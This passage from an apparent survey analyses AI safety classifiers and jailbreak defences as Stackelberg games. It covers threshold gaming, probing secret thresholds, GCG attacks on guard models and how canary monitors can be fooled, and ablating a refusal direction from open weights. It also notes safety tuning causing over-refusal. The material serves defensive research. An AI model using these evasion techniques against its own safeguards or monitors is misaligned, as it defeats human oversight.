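| 5.5 | harmless | passes unchanged | passes after a cut of 1.5 |
| 7 | harmful | passes after a cut of 1 | not worth editing |
| 8 | harmful | passes after a cut of 2 | not worth editing |
| 9.5 | harmful | not worth editing | not worth editing |

The Jury's payoff is 3 out of 5 with the threshold at 6 and 5 out of 5 with the threshold at 4. A defender who expects people to edit their texts should set the published threshold below the real boundary between harmless and harmful, by about as much as the attacker is willing to change a text's score to get it through. A developer who ignored the editing would find no fault with a threshold of 6, because it separates the original texts perfectly.

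Any threshold above 2.5 and up to 4 sorts all five texts correctly, so the Jury has no reason to prefer one to another. The harmless authors prefer a higher threshold, because they have to cut only 2 points between them at a threshold of 4, but 4 points at a threshold of 3. They may also gain less from passing than the attackers do. If passing is worth only 1 to a harmless author, the one whose text scores 5.5 will give up even at a threshold of 4, and the safeguard will refuse a harmless request.

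*Strategic Filtering*, a model of content moderation, weighs these harms directly by setting free speech against the distortion that a filter causes. The example shows why the balance depends on whose rewriting counts. At a threshold of 6, the harmful authors cut 3 points and the harmless ones cut none. At a threshold of 4, the harmless authors cut 2 points and the harmful ones choose not to rewrite. Total rewriting is lower at 4, but the harmless authors do all of it.

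The developer could also start at 6 and retrain on whatever arrives. The disguised texts would cluster just below 6, so the retrained filter might move its threshold to 5.8, and the attackers would follow it down. Their texts would soon score the same as the harmless text at 5.5, and no threshold could separate them. A developer who retrains this way takes the latest texts as given, whereas a Stackelberg leader considers how attackers will change them.

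Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, study when such retraining settles down. They look for a model that is already the best one for the data it provokes, and compare this to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's move is a best response to the other's. They build on an earlier result by Perdomo and colleagues, which uses the quantity

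ρ = Lβ/α.

L measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes. β limits how fast the slope of the training loss can change, and α is the loss's minimum upward curvature. Repeated retraining converges if ρ is below 1, but may not if ρ equals 1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The endless cycle that Dalvi and colleagues observed with their spam filter is a practical example of failing to converge.

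### Random and secret thresholds

A defender can also commit to a rule that involves chance, which game theorists call a mixed commitment. Suppose the safeguard in the example sets its threshold to either 4 or 6 with equal probability.

If the defender draws a new threshold at each attempt and retries carry no penalty, the defence protects no better than a fixed threshold of 6. The attacker brings the text just below 6 and resubmits it until it gets through, which takes two attempts on average. The harmful texts at 7 and 8 still get through. The harmless text at 5.5 is refused half the time, so people who don't retry are worse off than with a fixed threshold of 6. A chat model with random sampling has the same weakness if it refuses a request on one attempt and answers it on the next.

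Random draws do help when attempts are limited. If each attacker has a single attempt, the one whose text scores 8 must spend 2 for half a chance at something worth 3, an expected gain of only 1.5. The attacker whose text scores 7 spends only 1 for the same chance, so it is still worth trying, and the text gets through half the time. Charging for each attempt has a similar effect. An attacker needs two attempts on average, so the text at 8 stops being worthwhile once the charge reaches 0.5, and the text at 7 once it reaches 1.

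Now suppose the operator draws the threshold once and keeps it secret. Resubmitting the same text no longer helps, because the answer will be the same every time. But an attacker who submits a different, harmless text with a score of 5 learns whether the threshold is 4 or 6. Even if the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 10, an attacker who can work out the scores could locate it to within 0.01 in ten attempts by halving the range each time.

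Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a robust solution because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, and the details may also leak. They add that regulation sometimes requires transparency. But they allow that analysis may show secrecy is necessary for some problems.

Secrecy can even weaken deterrence. Suppose the attacker whose text scores 7 has no easy way to probe. If the operator publishes a threshold of 4, this attacker doesn't start, because getting through is worth only 3 points of change. If the operator secretly draws either 4 or 6, it is worth lowering the score by 1 point, to just below 6, because that is enough half the time. If it fails, the threshold must be 4, and another 2 points of change will achieve something worth 3. The first point of change has already been made, so the attacker continues and gets through whichever threshold the operator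 drew.

### Why the best random commitment can be fragile

Mixed commitments have a good record in physical security. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, mention randomised schedules for airport security, air marshals and fare inspectors, all computed from Stackelberg models. But they prove that the best such commitment usually depends on a tie between the attacker's best options, which the attacker could break against the defender.

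Suppose an operator can carefully check either requests for code or requests for essays, but not both, and chooses between them at random each time. The attacker makes one attempt and gains 1 if the check is on the other type of request. The operator loses 10 if harmful code gets out and 2 if a harmful essay does. Let p be the probability that the check is on code. The attacker's expected gain is then 1 − p from asking for code and p from asking for an essay.

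If p is above a half, the attacker asks for an essay and the operator's expected loss is 2p. If p is below a half, the attacker asks for code and the expected loss is 10(1 − p), which is more than 5. The operator wants p as low as possible without making the attacker switch to code, so the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is p = ½, with an expected loss of 1. At p = ½, however, both requests are equally good for the attacker, and choosing code would raise the operator's loss to 5.

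Bulinski and colleagues call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Their main theorem covers games in which each player has a finite number of options, the follower's payoffs can be anything, and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, such a game has a single best commitment, which either involves no randomness or is unstable. As in the example, if the follower strictly preferred one option, the leader could usually do better by shifting the probabilities a little, so the optimum has to lie where the follower is indifferent. The leader would be indifferent there only by coincidence. They also show that the leader's loss from the wrong choice is unlikely to be negligible.

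Randomness is still worth using. With p = 0.51, the attacker slightly prefers the essay, and the operator's loss rises only from 1 to 1.02. But an attacker who slightly misjudges the odds may still ask for code, which would give the operator an expected loss of 4.9. With p = 0.6, the loss is 1.2 and the attacker has a much clearer reason to choose the essay. Bulinski and colleagues recommend this sort of caution, although they note that the existing methods for computing robust commitments don't scale.

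Zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, are an exception to the theorem, because every strong Stackelberg equilibrium in them is stable. A safeguard that must also serve harmless users is not in a zero-sum game, because the developer and those users both gain when a harmless request passes.

### When the best commitment is easy to compute

In the threshold example, trying a few values of t was enough. Hardt and colleagues prove that something similar works whenever the cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

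c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns each input a number, and moving from x to y costs the increase in that number. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the 50 extra books, and going back costs nothing. The threshold example fits this case if the function assigns higher numbers to texts with lower risk scores.

With such a cost function, only the lowest-cost accepted input matters, because anyone who finds any accepted input worth the cost will find that one worth it too. Two classifiers that share this input therefore let in exactly the same people, even if they differ in other ways. This means the Jury can consider only rules that accept everything above some cost threshold. With m labelled examples, the algorithm needs to test at most m + 1 such rules, and it keeps the one that makes the fewest errors after allowing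 for gaming.

Hardt and colleagues also give a formula for how many examples are enough to guarantee a result close to the best possible. By this formula, guaranteeing a result within 10 percentage points of the best with 95% confidence takes about 400,000 examples. Such guarantees usually overstate the number needed, so the algorithm may do well with far fewer.

The result holds for any correct labelling h, even one that would be very hard to learn in the ordinary way. But "best possible" means the best that any classifier could achieve once everyone has responded, and whether an input passes then depends only on how easily it can be changed into one the classifier accepts. If harmful requests are as easy to disguise as harmless ones are to reword, even the best threshold will do badly.

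To test the method, Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half were spam. They assigned a rough penalty for changing each of 15 features. Removing a web address carried a high penalty because it defeats the message's purpose, while adding words carried a low one. They then deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong cost function. The simulated spammers faced different penalties from those it assumed, plus an extra one that grew with the square of the change.

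The algorithm still classified more accurately than a standard linear classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. This is evidence that approximate costs may be enough. However, the researchers invented both the assumed and the true costs, and no real spammer responded to either classifier.

### When it is hard

Many natural cost functions aren't separable. If c counts the words an attacker replaces, changing x into y takes as many replacements as changing y back into x, and going through a third text never takes fewer than going directly. A cost function with these properties is a metric. Hardt and colleagues prove that with metric costs, finding a commitment close to the best one is NP-hard, even if the Jury knows the correct label of every input. As with Lowd and Meek's NP-complete problem, no fast algorithm is known.

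The difficulty comes from inputs that others can move to in order to be accepted. In the proof, every move between two different inputs has a cost of either 1.5, which makes the move worth making, or 2.5, which doesn't. The Jury can't accept some good inputs directly, because a very common bad input is only 1.5 away and would move to them. It can let these good inputs through only by accepting other inputs nearby, but each of those also attracts some bad inputs. The Jury gains only if its choices overlap in the right way, and Hardt and colleagues set the costs so that this is possible exactly when a given logical formula has a solution.

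When the best solution is too hard to find, people usually settle for a local optimum, which they reach by improving a solution step by step until no small change helps. For a classifier, a small change could be relabelling a single input. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even this kind of local optimum is hard in general, again with metric costs and known labels. The problem is PLS-hard, where PLS is a class of local search problems that probably have no efficient general solution.

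Both theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that the classifiers developers actually build are hard to improve. Hardt and colleagues' theorem also applies only when the required accuracy becomes stricter as the number of possible inputs grows, so it doesn't rule out a quick method that always comes within, say, two percentage points of the best accuracy. A developer who trains a neural network changes the labels of many inputs at once, so the result on local optima doesn't apply directly. The theorems do rule out a general method that quickly finds the best commitment for every way of counting edits.

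Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to cost functions that are the minimum of several separable ones. For instance, an attacker might choose between rewording and translation, whichever has the lower cost. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. This is consistent with the hardness theorem, because every cost function on a finite set of inputs has this form if one allows enough alternatives.

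### The Stackelberg prediction game

In Hardt and colleagues' game, an author either moves far enough to pass or stays put. In an earlier model, Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game (2011), everyone moves a little. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest version of this game.

The learner commits to a list of weights w, and the score of a message x is w·x, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The correct score is y, but the sender would like the score to be z. The sender sees w and changes x into the message x̂ that minimises

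(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖².

The first term measures how far the score is from what the sender wants, and the second penalises the size of the change, with weight γ. The learner then chooses w so that the scores of the changed messages are as close as possible to the correct ones. This is a two-level optimisation, because the learner has to solve the sender's problem for each w before evaluating it.

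Here the sender's problem has an exact solution. If s is the score of the original message and a = ‖w‖²/γ, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, the changed message scores

(s + az) / (1 + a).

Suppose a spam message scores 8 and the sender wants a score of 0. If a is 1, the disguised message scores 4, and if a is ¼, it scores 6.4. Large weights help the sender, because a small change to a heavily weighted feature changes the score a lot. A learner who anticipates this has reason to keep the weights small, though smaller weights also shrink the differences between honest messages' scores.

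Two-level problems like this are NP-hard in general. The version with squared errors is an exception, and researchers have made it steadily faster to solve. Wang and colleagues replaced a method that solved about 30 large optimisation problems in succession with one that solves a single, simpler problem, and measured speed-ups of more than 20,000 times. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed another method, which only repeats steps that take little computation. These results all rely on the formula for the sender's response, which holds because the score is a weighted sum, and nobody has a comparable formula for the best disguise of a request to a language model.

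### Who moves first in a conversation

The developer of a chat model fixes its weights before the attacker writes anything, but the model produces each reply after it receives the prompt. A researcher can treat either the choice of weights or the reply as the defender's move. The defender is the leader, the player who moves first, if the move is the choice of weights, and the attacker is the leader if it is the reply.

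In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) model a game in which the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender sees it before choosing a reply. Their solution is a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. They prove that every reply in such an equilibrium is safe if a safe reply, such as a refusal, is always available.

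The proof requires little more than that assumption. Wen and colleagues call a reply safe if the defender's reward for it is at least zero. A refusal meets this condition, and the best reply earns at least as much as a refusal, so the best reply is safe too. The theorem applies to a defender who considers each prompt separately and always finds the best reply.

A real model uses one set of weights for all prompts, so training that improves one reply can spoil another. López-Ávila and colleagues saw this when their model learned to refuse political manipulation and began refusing many safe prompts too. Moving first wouldn't matter if a developer could store a perfect reply to every possible prompt. No developer can, so the weights are a real commitment, and attackers look for the prompts that they handle badly. Wen and colleagues recognise that the exact equilibrium is out of reach for language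 models, so they approximate it by training an attacker and a defender in turn. Once that training stops, the defender is fixed and the next attacker moves second.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, also treat replies as the defender's moves, but they call the defender the leader. After an opening prompt, each round begins with the defender's reply, which the attacker reads before writing the next prompt. The defender therefore commits to one reply at a time and has to consider what the attacker could do with it. In their example, a model that politely steers the conversation elsewhere avoids immediate harm but gives the attacker material for a follow-up question, whereas an outright refusal would have ended the attempt.

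Both papers describe a conversation and differ mainly in where the round starts. Neither game has a first stage in which the developer chooses the weights, whereas Hardt and colleagues' game consists of that stage followed by a single edit.

### What Han and Zhu tested

In Han and Zhu's game, a jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both. Blocking therefore carries no penalty, so a defender who blocks every prompt plays optimally. The game is also zero-sum, so the instability that Bulinski and colleagues describe can't arise, but only because the payoffs leave out harmless users.

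Since nobody can search the whole game, Han and Zhu define a local equilibrium. It holds at a point in the conversation if the current prompt fails and the average success rate of nearby prompts is at most a small number ε. They say that the attacker then has no profitable deviation in the neighbourhood, but a low average doesn't guarantee this. If 1 nearby prompt in 100 succeeds, the average is only 0.01, but the attacker can still profit by switching to that prompt.

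Their defence, the Purple Agent, explores prompts much as an attacker would. It stores those that succeeded, either in the real conversation or in its own simulations, and blocks any new prompt that is too close in meaning to one of them. It measures closeness using numerical representations of the prompts. Unlike most safeguards, this one changes while the attacker is searching.

Han and Zhu ran two automated searches against four models, with and without the defence, and repeated each experiment five times. On DeepSeek-V3, the stronger search found an average of 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it. The defence worked better against short attacks. The share of jailbreaks that remained was 29% after 50 rounds, 38% after 100 and 50% after 200. Results for the other models, all after 100 rounds of the stronger search, were weaker:

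| Model | Jailbreaks without defence | With the Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.8 | 27.2 |

For Llama, the improvement is about the size of the standard deviation between runs, so it may owe a good deal to chance.

These figures support the claim that remembering past successes makes an automated search less productive, but not that the defence "neutralizes" the threat, since a patient attacker still found dozens of jailbreaks. Han and Zhu infer from the few prompts it blocked that the defence is precise, but the experiments used only an attacker's prompts and no harmless requests. An ordinary user's experience could be quite different.

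They also did not report a value of ε for any of the models. Their evidence for a local equilibrium is a pair of plots in which successful prompts form dense clusters without the defence and isolated points with it. The blocking rule would produce that pattern even without an equilibrium, because the defence blocks everything close to a prompt that has succeeded, so later successes have to be further away. The plots also give little information about areas that the search hadn't reached.

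The Purple Agent learns from a successful jailbreak only if something recognises that the reply was harmful. An operator who can reliably recognise harmful replies could withhold them instead.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

Hardt and colleagues assume that both players know how much effort each edit takes, and that passing is worth the same to everyone. The developer of a language model doesn't know how much effort an edit takes or how much passing is worth to each attacker. In the threshold example, if passing is worth 5 instead of 3, a threshold of 4 stops only texts that start at 9 or above, and the harmful texts at 7 and 8 get through again. Each Contestant in the game also has to make a separate edit, but an attacker who finds a working disguise can publish it, and everyone else can then use it with almost no effort.

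The models also assume that people do whatever benefits them most. Some attackers enjoy the contest and will put in more effort than the answer is worth, so making attacks harder does not deter them. Others give up after one refusal when a slight rewording would have worked, which makes a safeguard look stronger in ordinary use than it is against a determined attacker.

The result depends just as much on what harmless users do. The threshold of 4 sorted all five texts correctly only because the harmless users reworded theirs. If they give up instead, the safeguard gets 3 out of 5 right, the same as with a threshold of 6. They are quite likely to give up, because someone with an innocent question may not know why the model refused it or what to change.

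The attacker's best response may also be impossible to compute, since Nelson and colleagues' guarantees don't extend to language models. This hinders attackers, but it also prevents the developer from calculating how they will respond to a given commitment. In practice, the developer trains or tests against the strongest attack available instead. If that attack misses small edits that a real attacker could find, the developer will choose a safeguard suited to a weaker opponent. Allowing for edits that no real attacker could find will make the safeguard needlessly strict for harmless users.

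## Repairing a safeguard after it is deployed

Most of the games so far end after the attacker responds. The developer of a hosted model can move again, by repairing the safeguard when an attack is discovered. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when this cycle of discovery and repair is enough to protect a system, and how much a developer should spend on it.

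### Three assumptions about repair

They describe a safeguard by the set of attacks it stops. An attack can be a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the documents and tools available to the model. If X_t is the set of attacks that are possible in round t, and D_t is the set that the current safeguard stops, the open attacks are

V_t = X_t \ D_t,

which means everything in X_t that is not in D_t. In each round, testers or incident reports bring some attacks to light and the developer updates the safeguard. The main theorem needs three assumptions:

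- Repairs work. If an open attack comes to light in one round, the safeguard stops it from the next round on.
- Repairs last. Once the safeguard stops an attack, every later version stops it too.
- Every open attack stays within reach. Whatever has happened so far, each one has a probability of at least ε of coming to light in the next round.

### How long it takes to stop every attack

An open attack stays open after the first round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, because discovery leads to repair. The same bound applies in each later round if the attack is still open, so the probability that it is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. The rounds don't have to be independent, since the third assumption holds whatever happened earlier.

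Now suppose there are N possible attacks, and let T be the first round in which none is open. The probability that at least one attack is still open can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so

P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as t grows. With probability 1, then, the developer eventually stops every attack.

For 10,000 attacks and a 5% chance that the repair is unfinished, Majumdar and Chavan's formula for the number of rounds is ln(10,000/0.05)/ε, rounded up. This gives 1,221 rounds if ε is 0.01 and 12,207 if ε is 0.001. The formula is slightly simplified, and solving the original bound exactly gives 1,215 and 12,200. With ε at 0.01, having ten times as many attacks would add only about 230 rounds, but if the attacks were ten times harder to find, the repair would take about ten times as many rounds.

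However, the number of open attacks, N, and the chance that each comes to light in a round, ε, are connected. For each of 10,000 open attacks to have a 1% chance of coming to light in a round, testers must find 100 of them in that round on average. If they instead draw one attack at random per round, they will need 97,876 rounds on average to find all 10,000, because they increasingly draw attacks that the developer has already dealt with.

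The process finishes much sooner if each repair stops a whole family of similar attacks. If the 10,000 attacks fall into 100 equal families, and finding one member is enough to fix its family, the average drops to 519 rounds. The theorem can't show whether repairs to a language model generalise that well. The process still finishes if repairs sometimes fail, but repairs that work half the time double the bound on the waiting time.

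An attack will still be found eventually if its chance of discovery falls over time, as long as it doesn't fall too quickly. Suppose that from round 2 onwards an undiscovered attack has a 1/n chance of being found in round n. The probability that it is still undiscovered after round n is then 1/n, which goes to zero. If the chance is 1/n² instead, the attack has a one-half probability of never being found. A developer who gradually loses interest in an old kind of attack may therefore never find the last examples of it.

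### When new attacks keep arriving

Longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible, so the set of possible attacks, X_t, can grow. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the developer will still eventually stop each attack that remains possible once it enters the set. But there may always be some attack that still works.

Even if a developer eventually repairs a safeguard against every attack, the number of attacks that still work can keep growing. Suppose three new attacks become possible every day and the developer repairs the safeguard against two a day, oldest first. The 600th attack becomes possible on day 200, and the developer blocks it on day 300. By then, 300 newer attacks still work, any one of which is enough for an attacker, and the backlog grows by one a day.

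The theorem is compatible with a result by Vassilev, which the paper cites, that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. Each version of the safeguard may miss some attacks, but these can differ from one version to the next.

### Repairs that later updates undo

For language models, the assumption that repairs last is probably the weakest of the three, because retraining a model on one kind of request can change how it handles others. Majumdar and Chavan cite work by Qi and colleagues in which further fine-tuning disrupted a model's safety tuning. In a milder example, López-Ávila and colleagues repaired a model's over-refusal, but the repair also made it refuse fewer harmful prompts.

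Even a small rate of relapse keeps some attacks working, however long the developer continues making repairs. Suppose that in each round of repairs, each attack that still works has a 1% chance of being blocked, and each blocked attack has a 0.1% chance of working again. New blocks and relapses balance when one attack in eleven works, so out of 10,000 attacks, about 909 will still work on average in the long run.

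Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of confirmed attacks and checking every new version of the safeguard against the whole list. They add a list of harmless prompts that the safeguard must allow, which matters because a safeguard that blocks everything would satisfy the theorem. To demonstrate this, they built a checking layer in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, on top of an open-source scanner called garak.

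Retesting a repaired safeguard on a list of prompts covers only those prompts, so a reworded attack may still succeed. A single retest in which the attack fails is also weak evidence if the model samples its replies at random. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 failed attempts in a row.

### Paying for discovery and for repair

Developers discover some attacks only after somebody has used them. They therefore have to divide a budget between finding weaknesses before attackers do and responding quickly after an attack. Majumdar and Chavan model this choice as a Stackelberg game about a single weakness.

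The developer commits to two rates: m, the rate of discovering the weakness before an attacker does, and μ, the rate of repairing it after a compromise. The attacker sees both and chooses a search effort a, which costs c per unit and produces discoveries at a rate of ra. Whoever finds the weakness first wins the race, so the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m). A successful attacker has access for 1/μ units of time on average, and each unit is worth v. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore

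(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first small amount of effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c, and further effort brings in less. An attacker should therefore not search at all if

mμ ≥ vr/c.

Call the right-hand side θ. Since only the product of the two rates matters here, faster repair can make up for slower discovery. If the product is below θ, the attacker's best effort is

a = (√(θm/μ) − m)/r,

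and the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

In the paper's baseline example, r, c and both of the developer's rates are 1, and v is 4, so θ is 4. The attacker chooses an effort of 1 and wins half the time. If the developer pays 1 for each unit added to either rate, raising both to 2 deters the attacker for a total of 2. Raising discovery alone to 4 would cost 3. In general, if discovery costs κ per unit and repair costs η, the cheapest rates that deter are

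m = √(ηθ/κ) and μ = √(κθ/η),

unless one of these is below what the developer already has. In that case the developer leaves that rate alone and raises only the other.

Deterrence can still cost more than it saves. Suppose the developer loses 8 for each unit of time the system stays compromised, discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2. Deterrence would cost about 3.43. Under the best plan, the developer spends 1.40 and has an expected loss of 1.63, for a total of 3.03, and the attacker wins a third of the time.

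Better discovery can also lead the attacker to search more. If each unit of effort costs the attacker only 0.25, θ is 16, and raising m from 1 to 4 raises the attacker's optimal effort from 3 to 4. The developer still gains, because the attacker's chance of winning falls from 75% to 50%.

Majumdar and Chavan also compared a developer who can buy both discovery and repair with one who can buy only discovery. Discovery cost 0.6 per unit and repair cost 1.2.

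| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Result with discovery only | Result with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | compromised for 0.79 time units on average | 0.30 time units |
| 0.25 | compromised for 0.58 time units | 0.25 time units |
| 0.6 | attacker deterred, at a cost of 3.40 | attacker deterred, at a cost of 2.58 |

When the attacker's effort cost 0.25, the chance of a compromise was 58% with both faster and slower repair. Faster repair helped only by shortening compromises, so a developer who counted only successful attacks would have missed the benefit.

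These numbers illustrate the model, and nobody has fitted them to real attacks. The simulations matched the formulas closely, but they drew their waiting times from the same model, so the match mostly confirms that the algebra is correct.

The game's payoffs also describe some attackers better than others. An attacker who has broken into a company's AI assistant gains more the longer the access lasts, but one who wants a single harmful answer has it as soon as the model replies, and a later repair doesn't change that. Quick repair does stop other people from using the same trick, but the game doesn't count this benefit because it has only one attacker. It also leaves out harmless users, who may lose something with every repair.

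### Noticing an evasion with a second classifier

A developer can't repair a safeguard against an attack that nobody has noticed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested ways to detect attacks on a guard model while it is running.

One type of monitor compares the guard's recent scores with a sample of its scores on normal traffic, and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. In 800 test runs, the prompts switched partway from harmless to mostly harmful. The monitor raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of runs, and took about 40 prompts on average to do so when it used the latest 100 scores. A switch that abrupt is easier to detect than most real changes. The monitor also needs a realistic sample of normal traffic. When Leong replaced the original harmless prompts with a more varied mixture, false alarms rose from 4.3%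 to 23.4%, and recalibrating on the mixture reduced them to 2.6%.

A successful evasion is harder to detect by monitoring the guard's scores, because the guard gives the harmful prompt a safe score, which looks normal. Leong took 22 prompts that had fooled a guard built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, and fed them to the monitor that was watching that guard. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

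Leong therefore added a second classifier, called a canary, that the attacker had not targeted. If the canary's score for a prompt differs from the guard's by more than a set threshold, the system raises an alarm. This threshold lets about one clean prompt in twenty trigger each canary.

The attack was GCG, the token search guided by a model's weights, and it got the guard to score 49 of 100 harmful prompts as safe. Llama Guard, acting as the canary, flagged 37 of those 49. It flagged only 6 when random tokens replaced the optimised ones, so it was not simply reacting to gibberish. Another classifier, Text-Moderation, flagged 46, and the two together flagged 48.

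| What the attacker knows | Outcome | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the canaries | at least one of two canaries raises the alarm for 98% | 48 of 49 |
| That a canary exists, but not its weights | the best single canary raises the alarm for 94% | 46 of 49 |
| The weights of both guard and canary | at least one of them still flags 45% | 9 of 20 |
| Both sets of weights, and tries to keep the two scores close | the guard still blocks 70% | 14 of 20 |

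The top two rows describe the same 49 prompts, since Leong assumes that an attacker without the canary's weights can only attack the guard. An attacker who could probe the canary with many queries might do better, but the study didn't test that. The bottom two rows concern different models and count blocked prompts instead of alarms, so the rise from 45% to 70% doesn't mean that attackers do worse when they know more. The 70% comes from only 20 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. On another pair of models, the guard blocked only 3 of 10 prompts.

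Some prompts in the third row had safe scores before the attack. Both models had originally flagged 13 of the prompts in that row, and the attacker got 6 of those 13 past both.

The 70% is also partly the result of how the attacker set up the search. If f is the guard's score and g is the canary's, the attacker tried to minimise

f + λ(g − f)²,

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the scores close. If the canary's score stays at 1, the minimum is where the gap between the scores is 1/(2λ). Leong set λ to 2, which gives a gap of 0.25 and leaves the guard's score at 0.75. The guard blocks anything above 0.5, so the attacker fails. A less cautious attacker would choose a smaller λ. In a later set of runs, the guard blocked 60% of prompts with λ at 8 and only 25% with λ at 0.5.

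The alarm goes off only when the two models disagree, which means one of them is wrong. In a separate test with two general-purpose language models, it went off for just 1 of 50 harmful prompts, because both models usually recognised the harm. Missing those prompts does little damage, since the main model would have blocked them anyway. It is worse when a prompt fools both models, as one of the other 49 did. If the developer relies on the canary alone to discover attacks, such a prompt has no chance of being discovered, and the coverage theorem no longer applies.

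### Weights that nobody can recall

A repair doesn't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 public models with altered safety behaviour.

Releasing a model's weights is an irreversible commitment because the developer cannot repair downloaded copies. In Majumdar and Chavan's investment game, these copies have a repair rate, μ, of zero. The discovery rate needed for deterrence is θ/μ, which grows without limit as μ approaches zero, so no amount of discovery can compensate for the lack of repairs.

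### Making refusals harder to remove

An attacker who has the weights can also edit the model instead of the request. In many models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations, or a small set of directions. The attacker can estimate this direction by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and then remove it without any training. The model stops refusing but keeps most of its abilities.

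Developers apply the Decoy Direction Optimization defence before release. It rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output, so that harmful prompts produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. The attacker's comparison then mostly picks up this decoy signal, and removing the decoy does little to weaken the model's refusals.

Muhamed and colleagues describe the contest as a Stackelberg game. The developer commits to an edited model, and the attacker chooses how to attack it. The attacker's payoff is

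S − k · max(0, U₀ − U) − c,

where S is the attack success rate, U is the capability that the model has left, U₀ is the least that the attacker will accept without a penalty, k is the weight of that penalty, and c is the cost of the attack. The developer wants S to be low, but also loses if the defence itself damages the model or is expensive to apply. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the developer plans for the most harmful one. This avoids the reliance on favourable ties that Bulinski and colleagues criticise.

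Suppose U₀ is 7 on a ten-point scale and k is 0.2. An attacker has reached a 40% success rate with capability still at 7. Removing another direction would raise success to 60% but lower capability to 5.5. The attacker would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3 (0.2 × 1.5), so they should stop. A good defence pushes attackers into choices like this one, where raising the success rate makes the model less useful to them.

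The method simulates a standard removal attack and adjusts the decoys to mislead it, rather than solving this game directly. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of such attacks fell from 85% to about 2%, and it was below 10% on all six model families in the main tests. One run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas the competing defences require hours of retraining.

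The defence was much weaker against an attacker who kept adapting. An attacker who estimated and removed new directions up to eight times succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best of the trained defences. After eight rounds, the model still scored 5.82 out of 10 on a test of conversation, down from 7.89 for the original model. Muhamed and colleagues count this score in the defence's favour, because it shows that the remaining refusals don't come from a broken model. In their own game, though, it also means that the attacker lost only about two points of capability, which many attackers would accept.

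Attacks that used a second model to reword requests still succeeded 36% of the time. The tests left out attackers who train the model further or who have the version from before the edit. Attackers can download the old version of a model that is already public, so the decoys have to be in place before the first release.

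## Training models and classifiers so that small changes do not flip them

A repair addresses an attack that somebody has already found. Before anyone finds an attack, training can also increase the size of the change needed to get through, so that fewer small edits work. The best way to do this depends on why small edits work against models that have had safety tuning.

### Why ordinary safety tuning can leave a low escape cost

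Safety tuning uses a comparatively small set of examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests it can already answer. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied what this changes inside the model. They built an artificial language in which every instruction combines an operation with something to perform it on, because harm often lies in the combination. Designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. They taught small models to follow such instructions, then tuned them to output a special token instead of an answer when the combination was harmful.

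The tuning changed the weights slightly, just enough to make harmful inputs largely cancel out when a layer multiplies them by its weights. For example, the weights (1, −1) turn the input (2, 2) into 0 but (3, 1) into 2. The tuning had little effect on harmless inputs.

This adjustment worked only if the layers concerned represented an input as harmful. The researchers made artificial jailbreaks by asking for a harmful and a harmless operation together, or by using a synonym missing from the tuning examples. The model represented these inputs much like harmless ones, so the adjustment did not take effect and the model answered. The detailed evidence comes from small models, although the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in the study also separated safe inputs from unsafe ones.

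The result suggests why a small edit can be enough to get through. Tuning leaves the model able to answer and adds a small mechanism that blocks the answer, so an edit only has to avoid triggering that mechanism.

Coalson and Hong (2026) found in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that the refusal mechanism in several open models is also narrow. When they removed the single refusal direction that Muhamed and colleagues' decoys are meant to hide, the success rate of unaltered harmful prompts rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92% in four models. Jailbreaks mostly weakened the signal along the same direction, by up to 83%.

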